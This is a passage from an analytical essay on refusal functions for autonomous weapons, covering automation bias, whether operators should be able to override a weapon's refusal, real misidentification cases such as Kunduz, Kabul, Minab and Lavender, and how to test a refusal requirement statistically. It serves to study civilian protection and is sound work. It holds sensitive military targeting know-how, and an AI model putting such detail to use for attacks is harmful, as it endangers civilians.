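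Automation bias threatens a row of the table that looks safe, the one where the operator recognises a hospital and the machine does not. With the earlier error rates, 9.5 per cent of protected targets fall in that row. If operators abandon their correct judgement in a share $b$ of those cases, the joint miss rate becomes

$$0.5\% + 9.5\% \times b$$

At the cadets' predicted 8.3 per cent, this comes to 1.3 per cent. Once $b$ exceeds about 47 per cent, the pair miss more protected targets than the operator would alone. The reversal rates in Holbrook's experiments were higher than that, but they cover all disagreements, and people who had been right were less likely to change their minds. The danger is real, but these studies do not show whether a trained crew would reach that point. They do cast doubt on the idea that Devitt and colleagues' "safety net" does not reduce the protection a person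 would provide without it.

A MinAI weapon also usually stays silent rather than announcing that a target is unprotected. An operator may then fail to act because no alert sounded, an error of omission that Kahn and colleagues did not test for. Experience may not help much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI, and another in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong about half the time, so a much more reliable refusal function might make its operators more prone to automation bias than those results suggest.

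Asking soldiers whether they would defer to a machine is a poor way to find out whether they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. But USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found in a simulated task that aviators' stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how they used it.

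### When warnings are often wrong

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) used simulated drone missions to study how false alarms affect compliance and how misses affect reliance. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor drones with an imperfect collision warning. People complied less with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, and relied less on the one prone to misses. Their trust fell by similar amounts in both cases.

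None of these studies tested a weapon's refusals, so applying their findings to such refusals is an inference. A false refusal is a kind of false alarm, and operators who see many of them will probably start overriding refusals by habit, or switch the function off if they can.

The share of refusals that are false depends on where a crew fights. In the dusk-tent example, the weapon with a threshold of 0.3 missed 6 per cent of protected tents and refused to attack 33 per cent of command posts. Its refusals would be false 58 per cent of the time where one candidate in five is protected, but less than 4 per cent of the time where nine in ten are. A crew that learned to dismiss refusals in open country could keep dismissing them in a town, where nearly every refusal is correct.

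A more cautious threshold can protect fewer people if it leads operators to override more correct refusals. Suppose operators override 10 per cent of correct refusals when the threshold is 0.5. The weapon fails to recognise 14 of every 100 protected tents, and operators override its refusal for another 8.6. That leaves 22.6 unprotected. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 cuts the recognition failures to 6, but the extra false refusals may make operators less patient. If they override more than about 18 per cent of correct refusals, more tents are left unprotected than before.

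Operators in war may also learn the wrong lesson from each kind of error. Jackson and colleagues made misses and false alarms equally noticeable. In combat, if a weapon refuses to attack a command post, the operators' side will notice because the post keeps directing fire. But if the crew destroys a tent that was a clinic, nobody may tell them. Operators would then learn to distrust the weapon's refusals but still trust it when it doesn't refuse, and both habits lead to protected people being killed.

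### Whether a person should be able to override

One reason to allow overrides is that people may have information the classifier lacks. Troops may be under fire from a building that it labels a clinic, or a commander may know that a hospital has lost its protection after a warning went unheeded. Without an override, enemies who paint false crosses would also keep benefiting from them until an engineer changed the software. Ramos argues that close ground combat depends on reading intent and context, which computers cannot do, and that machines should inform lethal decisions but not make them. That argument concerns machines that decide to kill, so it applies less strongly to a machine that can only refuse. Ramos also concedes that an AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan.

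The table shows the case against an override. The machine's refusal saves a protected target only when the operator has judged that target lawful to attack. If the operator always overrides the refusal, no such target is saved and the joint miss rate returns to 5 per cent. Kahn and colleagues give a real example from 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. Galliott and Scholz accordingly describe MinAI as a hard-coded "suppressor of human-generated lethal action".

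Being the better judge does not justify an override either. Take the operator and machine from the earlier example, with independent errors and half of all candidates protected. When the operator judges a target lawful and the machine refuses, the chance that the target is protected is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.32$$

Nearly one override in three would strike something protected, even though the operator makes half as many errors as the machine. Where only a fifth of candidates are protected, about one override in nine still would. An operator who disagrees after looking only at the same picture as the machine should let the refusal stand. New evidence, such as a ground observer's sighting of a rocket launcher inside the tent, changes the calculation.

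Arkin told Hyman that his design for the ethical governor includes a control that works like a big red "don't shoot" button. To override a refusal, however, the operator must hear why the machine refused, and two people must then approve the attack. The second approval helps only if the second person contributes something the first did not. If each would wrongly approve 40 per cent of the time, two people judging independently would both do so in 16 per cent of cases, but two people persuaded by the same blurred image could both do so in nearly 40 per cent.

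Others would settle more of this before the mission. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that the right amount of human control depends on how uncertain an engagement is, and contrasts a fixed, known target with an unidentified moving one. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) prefer that commanders set intent and limits in advance rather than have operators manage each action. Either view could support a rule that the crew cannot override a refusal to strike a registered hospital, and that only a headquarters able to check whether staff have issued a warning can lift it. For an unregistered vehicle, the crew might be allowed to override if they can name evidence that the weapon did not have. This seems better than a single rule for every refusal, though it would sometimes leave troops under fire waiting for an answer.

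Experiments could settle much of the factual disagreement. Researchers could show trained crews the same footage with and without the option to override a refusal, vary how often refusals are false, and count the protected and lawful targets attacked under each rule. They could also test ways to reduce deference to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see its advice, which reduced overtrust in an earlier study about planning healthy meals. Deliberation would have to involve more than committing to an answer first, because their own participants did that and still reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed. How to weigh attacks on protected targets against failures to attack lawful ones would remain a moral and legal judgement.

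### When there is no time to look

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how approval might fail when a fighter pilot supervises drones, because the pilot could overlook one civilian aircraft in a rapid list of supposed threats.

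The experimental evidence on haste is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants switched about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined a shorter time limit with more hidden features and always came last, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the time limit. Participants in Holbrook's experiments could take as long as they liked over the final image and still gave way most of the time, so removing the time limit would not by itself prevent deference.

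Lack of time does the clearest damage when the operator never judges the target. Suppose the operator can examine only half the targets, and the weapon attacks unless someone objects. Together, the operator and classifier miss 0.5 per cent of the protected targets the operator examines and 10 per cent of the rest. The average is 5.25 per cent, slightly worse than a careful operator working alone. If the weapon instead holds fire until the operator approves, the same lack of time causes false refusals. Commanders would then be under pressure to hire more operators or accept quicker approvals, but approving a target without examining it gives no more protection than failing to object.

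## What real strikes show about misidentification

The record of real strikes is much patchier than data from experiments, where the researcher already knows which targets are civilian. After a real strike, somebody has to work this out, often from rubble, witnesses and the same poor video that misled the attacker. But the record includes causes of error that experiments leave out, such as old target files, missing radio equipment and families who are indoors when a drone passes over.

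### Two thousand incidents

The broadest evidence comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. Its analysts developed their method to study friendly fire, reconstructing each incident from investigation reports, data from combat systems and news coverage. In 2003 one of those incidents turned out to have harmed civilians too, and CNA began studying civilian harm in the same way. For Afghanistan, it used a record of incidents that international forces began keeping in late 2008, originally to counter outside allegations. CNA later studied Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, and its collection reached about 2,000 incidents, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022).

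CNA found that when civilians died in Afghanistan, about half the time the attackers had mistaken a civilian target for a military one. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near a lawful target. A more accurate bomb may spare people near a lawful target, but it doesn't protect civilians whom attackers have mistaken for a military target, so misidentification needs a different remedy.

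Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, civilians look or behave like a threat. In a misassociation, correct information about a fighter is attached to someone else, as when a drone tracking a fighter's car through traffic ends up following a different one. Even a classifier that recognised cars perfectly would not detect the swap. To catch it, a refusal function would have to check that the car in view is still the one someone identified, and refuse if it had lost track of that car.

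The figure of one half applies only to Afghanistan. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts the full collection into twelve pathways to harm, and one incident can follow several of them. The incidents come mainly from American and allied operations, and Lewis and Ilachinski analyze only accidental harm, which excludes armies that attack civilians on purpose. Devitt and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the 2,000 cases to human error, but Lewis is a co-author, so this is not independent confirmation. A machine would not necessarily have done better, because the people often lacked information that the machine would have lacked too.

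Other records give very different shares for misidentification. Azmat Khan, a journalist, sued the Department of Defense for its assessments of alleged civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Hathaway and Khan (2024) analyse more than 1,300 of them in *“Mistakes” in War*. Misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of the cases the military accepted as credible, but it was a major factor at 17 per cent of the sites the New York Times visited. The second figure represents only about six cases, because Khan could find the exact impact area and interview survivors in just 35 instances.

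Some of the gap between these figures and CNA's must reflect different wars and kinds of operation. The Afghan records also covered checkpoints, where soldiers had to judge approaching cars in seconds. But misidentification is probably also undercounted, because a military that still believes it killed a fighter will record the case as a success.

### An aircraft that fitted a missile's profile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes both incidents to a mix of human and machine failures.

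The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's profile for such missiles was broad because it covered types from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but the Tornado didn't respond, probably because its equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had limited information about other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

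The system was in effect applying an allowlist rule, because it looked for a specified type of target and found a match. A narrower profile might have produced a refusal, as might a feed from other radars showing that the track had come from a friendly flight. The missing transponder reply should have counted for little, since an aircraft with a broken transponder and an enemy missile both fail to reply. Yet a rule that refuses whenever a track is ambiguous would be dangerous here, because a real anti-radiation missile would hit the battery while the crew waited for better information.

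The laws of war do not protect an army's own pilots from its own side, so the Patriot cases are evidence about automated classification, not about protected people. Airliners are a closer match for protected targets. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot incidents alongside three airliners that air-defence crews shot down, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Airliners transmit identification codes, so a blocklist rule could bar attacks on any aircraft sending a civilian code. The launcher would need a receiver for those codes, and its crew would have to accept the risk that an enemy aircraft might copy one.

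### A hospital on the list

The Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz was on the American no-strike list when a US gunship attacked it on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. Devitt and colleagues describe the attack as a short-notice operation to defend troops on the ground.

According to US Central Command's account of its investigation, released in April 2016, the gunship took off in a hurry, without the no-strike list on board. Its intended target was a government building that the Taliban had seized. When the crew entered the coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field, so they looked for the nearest large building that fitted a verbal description and settled on the hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that did have the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it.

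This is the clearest case for a refusal function. A location-based blocklist would have stopped the attack if the list had been on the aircraft, and the software would have needed only the coordinates of the guns' aim point. Recognition would have been less reliable because it was night and the crew were using infrared sensors. An allowlist rule would have failed if it had accepted the crew's evidence, because the hospital fit the description they had.

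A restricted list protects a building only while the building is on it. Hathaway and Khan describe a hospital in Mosul that the military took off its restricted list after concluding that civilians had left and only Islamic State was using it. In the week before the strike, analysts saw children there. The planners decided that attacking at night would deal with the concern, but the strike killed at least four civilians. In Tabqa, Syria, the military attacked a supposed weapons factory that had earlier been a bakery and food distribution centre, using intelligence that was ten and twenty-eight months old.

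A Kunduz-style veto inside the weapon would not have stopped the Mosul attack, because people had already removed the hospital from the list the weapon would have checked. The sight of the children should have prevented the attack. A refusal rule could use that information only if seeing civilians at a delisted site put the site back on the list until somebody had investigated.

### Ordinary conduct read as hostile

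On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone killed an Afghan aid worker and nine other civilians. The military believed he was an Islamic State bomber on his way to attack the airport. Hathaway and Khan list some of the evidence against him: he had loaded a package "gingerly" into his car, he had stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone had opened and shut a gate behind the car.

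An observation is evidence of an attack only if it is more common among attackers than among other people. Opening and shutting a gate was little evidence of an attack in Kabul, because nearly everyone who owned a gate did it. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is a bomber, and analysts make ten observations of a driver that are equally common among bombers and everyone else. The probability that the driver is a bomber should stay at one in 1,000. If the analysts mistakenly double the odds after each observation, it rises to about one in two.

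An earlier strike in Mosul shows how hard it can be to disprove such a belief. The military took men opening a gate for cars as a sign of controlled access to an Islamic State base. It saw no weapons but discounted their absence, reasoning that the group hid its weapons from drones. The strike killed four civilians in two homes. A classifier trained on these analysts' labels would learn to treat a gate and several men as a military headquarters.

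A rule based on emblems or hospital locations would not have helped in Kabul, because the car had no protected sign. An allowlist rule that required direct evidence, such as a visible explosive, would have triggered a refusal. The check on whether the sensor could have shown the relevant evidence would also have done so, if engineers had written it to cover the contents of a package. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake, as Marguiles notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025).

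Refusing would have seemed very risky at the time, because three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 American troops at the airport. Better information would have helped more than a stricter threshold, and some of it existed. The car had stopped at the premises of the driver's employer, an organisation registered with the US government's aid agency. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military checked suspects' routes for places linked to the enemy but had no equivalent process for places that suggested innocence.

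The misidentification also explains only part of the harm. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) notes that the military did not see the children because they were outside the frame of the video. The children would still have been civilians even if the driver had been a bomber. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, and crews in Afghanistan had at one time learned to switch to a wider view first.

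*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the Kabul strike did not use Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone video and other intelligence. A member of the Maven team later claimed that AI on the drone's feed would have saved all ten people. Software that scanned a wider area for people could plausibly have warned about the children. It is much less clear that the software would have identified the driver as harmless, because that depended on what his actions meant.

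### A school beside a naval base

On the first day of the US–Iran war in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that United Nations and Iranian officials put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them children under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images, which found that the school building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

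The claims about AI have much less support. While an investigation was still under way, Lawfare reported speculation that a version of Anthropic's Claude made for defence work might be partly to blame. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) asserts that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack, but it is a machine-written entry in an AI incident database, with a notice warning readers not to treat it as the OECD's view. Neither source presents evidence of what any AI system recommended about the school. Lawfare argues that the question of AI's role distracts from a target selection process that is deeply flawed with or without AI.

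The history of the wall suggests one possible cause. If the planners relied on a file that predated the wall, the school would have appeared as another building on a military base. The weapon could then have hit exactly the point they chose. A no-strike list would have prevented the strike only if somebody had added the school to it after the wall separated the school from the base. An allowlist rule would have refused the strike if approval to attack a building lapsed whenever newer images showed a change to the site. The software would have needed recent satellite images and someone to check what the new wall was for.

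A camera in the missile's nose would have been a poor substitute for an accurate target file, because with the children in class it would have shown a roof near a naval base. CNA had argued in 2018, from earlier battlefield cases, that control over the final decision to fire is not enough to protect civilians, and a target file that is wrong before launch is a good example of why.

### The people beside the target

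On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. It may be the first reported case of a fully autonomous drone killing civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators think no human was controlling the drone. Their evidence is that it had a camera but no antenna, flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, and carried a small Nvidia computer that could have made the targeting decision.

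Investigators also examined the drone's code, which they said showed the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They said an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks out a target such as propane tanks. The evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

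If the investigators are right, the classifier was searching for tanks and apparently found them, and the victims were bystanders it had not misidentified. A test of its accuracy on tanks could have given this attack a perfect score.

Whether the operator chose a lawful target is a separate question. A petrol station could be a lawful target if, for example, it supplied an army. If this one did not, the attack was already unlawful when the drone was launched. An allowlist rule would not have stopped the attack, because whoever programmed the drone had put tanks on the list.

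To protect bystanders, the refusal rule needs another condition. Let $B$ mean that the system detects people within the area the attack would endanger. Adding it to the earlier conditions (something protected recognised, no specified target recognised, or a sensor unable to show what matters) gives

$$R \iff P \lor \neg T \lor \neg V \lor B$$

In this version, $V$ must also cover people, so the weapon refuses when it could not have detected anyone present. People inside a shop or a parked car are invisible to most cameras, so a strict version would refuse nearly every target in a town. The system also needs a realistic estimate of the danger area. Lewis and Ilachinski list secondary explosions among the causes of unexpected harm, and gas tanks can extend the danger well beyond the reach of the drone's warhead.

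The bystander condition is stricter than the proportionality rule, which permits some expected civilian harm. A programmer could replace $B$ with a limit on the number of people, but somebody would have to choose the limit in advance. If the limit were wrong for a particular target, nobody could override a drone with no antenna, so refusing whenever it detects anyone is easier to defend.

### Somalia before and after Maven

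The Pentagon introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, compares the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, and the last row below is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
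|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate. The remaining 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the number of such strikes was small, roughly 9 before and at least 31 after, so the difference could easily be chance.

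Other changes happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Maven's early effect is also unclear. Kraus, reviewing Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half its detections were wrong.

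The study therefore cannot show that AI caused the deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures also don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer. Maven either had no benefit or had one too small to outweigh everything else that changed. Palantir, which makes Maven's main software, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon.

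Official figures from the period are far lower. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020). They were a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 strike. The military's investigation found that the strike team had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

Airwars' own numbers also depend on which reports it counts. Its *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only cases with fair evidence or official confirmation. The study's minimum for just four years is 104, higher than the 91 above, so it must include some weaker reports.

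Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven appears to have worked as designed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the compound that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly concluded that it was hostile. An allowlist rule that required a hostile act, not just a vehicle near a raid, might have spared them.

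### What Lavender's 10 per cent measured

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

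According to Abraham's sources, the 10 per cent figure came from a manual check of several hundred people whom the system had marked. About nine in ten turned out to be linked to Hamas, so the figure is the share of marked people who had no such link. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a civilian population of roughly 2.2 million, and either percentage could correctly be called the system's error rate.

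The check is also limited because it compared the system's output with the army's own view of who belonged to Hamas, and a link to Hamas does not always make someone a lawful target. The result applies only to the threshold in use at the time. One of Abraham's sources said the number of suspects depended on where the army set that threshold. A lower threshold would probably bring in a larger share of people with no link to Hamas.

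The 10 per cent also excludes bystanders. Abraham's sources said the army was at times willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. Families and neighbours could make up nearly all the civilian dead in such an attack, even if the system had identified the militant correctly.

For a tool like Lavender, a refusal would mean leaving a name off the list. An allowlist rule could require evidence of a current fighting role from a source the software had not used. Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name and mainly checked that the person was male. That check would catch some wrong names but would miss a male civilian who had a fighter's old phone.

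### The refusals that nobody counts

These cases cannot give an error rate for people or machines, because they include only attacks that went ahead. A miss rate also depends on how many protected targets the attackers considered and spared. An army that wrongly attacked 20 protected targets would produce the same list of cases whether it spared 80 others, a miss rate of 20 per cent, or 19,980 others, a miss rate of 0.1 per cent.

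CNA's rate of civilian harm divides the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes, so it leaves out attacks that somebody called off. The rate is still useful for noticing when operations become more dangerous for civilians. In January 2011 CNA alerted the headquarters in Afghanistan to a worsening trend, and the rate fell again after commanders changed their procedures.

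Correct refusals to fire are known mostly through anecdotes. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to get a better view, saw that the diggers were children, and did not fire. Such an event gives military investigators no reason to open a case, unlike the bombing of the cotton gin near Raqqa, which a task force had mistaken for an explosives factory.

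Even the number of mistaken attacks is uncertain. Most of the American assessments that Hathaway and Khan studied began with an allegation from Airwars, so a strike that nobody reported was unlikely to be assessed. In one of the Mosul cases, an equipment fault left no video to review. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

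The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes an investigation that identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian killed in strikes that the US acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. According to Airwars, those strikes hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The acknowledgement covers the whole series, so it does not establish what the software contributed to the strike that killed al-Rawi.

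A weapon with a refusal function could at least log every refusal, along with the image and the score. An army could count the refusals from this log, but it couldn't tell how many were correct without finding out what was in each tent the weapon spared. It has little reason to send anyone to look unless someone starts shooting from the tent.

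## Testing a refusal function and arguing that it is safe enough

Testers on a range know what is inside every tent, which investigators of a real strike seldom do. They can therefore count missed protections and false refusals, as long as they agree beforehand on what counts as each. An order to "refuse protected targets" is too vague for this because it doesn't specify which targets, through which sensor, how often the weapon may fail, or what it should do instead of attacking.

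### A requirement that testers can check

The requirement below is for marked medical vehicles. The weapon is an imaginary drone that flies at 25 metres per second, carries a colour camera and selects vehicles on its own. The numbers are illustrative, but a real requirement would need every row.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Any road vehicle with a red cross, crescent or crystal at least one metre across on a surface facing the drone. Vans, lorries and armoured ambulances count as separate groups. |
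| Conditions covered | Daylight, a distance at which a one-metre emblem would be at least 20 pixels wide, and a clear view of at least half the vehicle |
| What counts as one case | One approach to one vehicle. It is a miss if the drone would have attacked at any moment. |
| Maximum miss rate | 0.1 per cent of approaches, in each group |
| Confidence | 95 per cent, in each group |
| False refusals | At most 20 per cent of approaches to lawful military vehicles in the same conditions |
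| Missing data | Refuse if the camera fails, the image freezes, or any condition above is unmet or unknown |
| Fallback | Break off at least 100 metres away, fly to a holding area chosen before launch, report the refusal, and leave that vehicle alone until a person has reviewed the case |

Without the row on false refusals, a drone that refused every target would pass the test despite being useless as a weapon.

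A manufacturer can make almost any miss rate look good by narrowing the conditions it applies to. The missing-data row closes this loophole by requiring the drone to refuse wherever those conditions don't hold, so narrowing them makes the drone refuse more often. Testers have to check this too, by staging approaches at dusk or from too far away and confirming that the drone refuses.

The rows must also be consistent with each other. With the 3,840-pixel camera described earlier, a one-metre cross emblem reaches 20 pixels at about 137 metres. The drone must break off by 100 metres, so it has about one and a half seconds to detect the emblem.

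Whether 0.1 per cent is strict enough depends on how many ambulances the drones will meet. In 500 approaches, a drone that only just met the limit would have a 39 per cent chance of attacking at least one ambulance ($1 - 0.999^{500}$). At 0.01 per cent, the chance would be 5 per cent. These figures do not cover unmarked ambulances, which need a separate requirement.

### How many approaches a test needs

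Let $p$ be the true miss rate, and suppose testers stage $n$ independent approaches to marked ambulances. The chance that the drone misses none of them is $(1-p)^n$. If testers see no misses, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every value of $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The highest rate they cannot rule out is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Testers can allow a few misses if they fix the number in advance and run a longer test.

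| Misses allowed | Approaches needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Approaches needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

With three groups of vehicles, the example needs 8,985 approaches without a miss. To be 95 per cent confident that all three groups are within the limit at once, the army needs 4,093 per group, or about 12,300 in total.

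A test this strict will also fail many good weapons. A drone with a true miss rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would get through 2,995 approaches without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. To pass four times in five, a drone would need a miss rate about one-thirteenth of the limit. A fairer test for the 0.05 per cent drone would allow up to twelve misses in about 19,400 approaches.

A manufacturer whose drone fails will want to adjust it and try again. A drone exactly at the limit passes the zero-miss test one time in twenty. If the adjustments make no real difference, its chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests is 40 per cent. A pass therefore means little unless the manufacturer also discloses any failed attempts.

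At ten staged approaches a day, 3,000 would take 300 days and 30,000 more than eight years. Simulation is faster and is a good way to find failures. But 30,000 simulated approaches without a miss put an upper bound on the miss rate only in the simulator, which may have cleaner paint and thinner smoke than a war.

### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 cases

The formula assumes that each case is a new chance to fail, so 3,000 images of one ambulance should not count as 3,000 cases. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects that many in 100 seconds. If the drone recognises the cross in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, because the vehicle, the light and the angle have hardly changed.

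Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for how much information such clusters contain. With $m$ frames from each approach and a correlation $\rho$ between frames of the same approach, $n$ frames are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose testers film 60 approaches and keep 50 frames from each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 118 cases. A perfect score then shows only that the miss rate is below about 2.5 per cent, 25 times the limit in the example.

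Counting approaches instead of frames removes most of this problem, but approaches can also resemble one another. An army that flew 3,000 approaches to the same ten ambulances would learn a lot about those ten, but even if it had picked them at random, it could not rule out that the drone always misses a quarter of all ambulances. A test report should therefore give the number of different vehicles, sites and days as well as the number of approaches.

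### How a refusal can do harm

A missed emblem is only one of the ways in which a refusal function can fail. To find the others, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. One widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Analysts take each command in a system and look for four ways in which it could be dangerous. For the command "refuse", they might find these:

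- The command is missing, and the drone attacks a marked ambulance.
- The command does harm. A ship's defensive gun refuses to fire at an incoming missile because the radar track resembles an airliner's.
- The command comes too late. The drone recognises the cross at 40 metres, when it can no longer turn away.
- The command ends too soon or lasts too long. Smoke covers the cross, the protected score falls and the drone resumes its attack, or it circles until its battery is empty and drops onto a street.

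Counting classifier errors reveals only the missing command. The smoke is the reason the example has a rule against approaching the same vehicle again.

### What the weapon does instead of attacking

A weapon in the air has to come down somewhere, and each way of breaking off an attack has its own danger.

| Fallback | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abort: stop the attack and circle or return | The weapon has fuel and can fly on | It runs out of fuel over people |
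| Divert: steer to a place chosen beforehand | It has time and height to get there | Someone has moved into that place since |
| Self-neutralise: disable or destroy the warhead | The mechanism works, away from people | Debris falls, or someone finds a live warhead |
| Hand back: let a person decide | The link works and there is time to look | Nobody answers, or somebody approves in haste |

Fast weapons have the fewest options after a refusal. Suppose a missile travels at 250 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity. With $t$ seconds left, it can shift its point of impact by about $\frac{1}{2} \times 20 \times t^2$ metres, or 40 metres if two seconds remain. To miss by 100 metres, it has to start turning 3.2 seconds before impact, about 790 metres away. At that distance, the drone's camera would show a one-metre cross less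 than four pixels wide. Testers should therefore measure recognition at the last point where a refusal can still change the outcome.

Self-neutralising mechanisms need their own tests under field conditions. The M85, a cluster-munition bomblet with a self-destruct device, had a failure rate of around 1 per cent or less in trials. Colin King and colleagues examined strike sites in Lebanon in 2007 and estimated a failure rate there of 5 to 10 per cent.

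The reliability of the fallback also limits what the classifier can achieve. If the drone recognises every ambulance but its abort command fails once in every 100 attempts, it will attack 1 per cent of them, ten times the limit. This is another reason to count whole approaches instead of classifications.

A slow drone can combine the options. It could circle while it waits for an answer, return home if none comes within a minute, divert if fuel is short, and disable its warhead only as a last resort. Importantly, it must not attack if it receives no answer.

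Defensive weapons, like the Patriot, have no such safe default, because holding fire on a real missile can kill the people they defend. The best remedies come before the decision to fire. They include a feed of flight plans, a radio warning and, for a ship, a position farther from the air routes. For these weapons, a rule to refuse when in doubt needs a limit on how long the doubt may last and a plan to protect the crew in the meantime.

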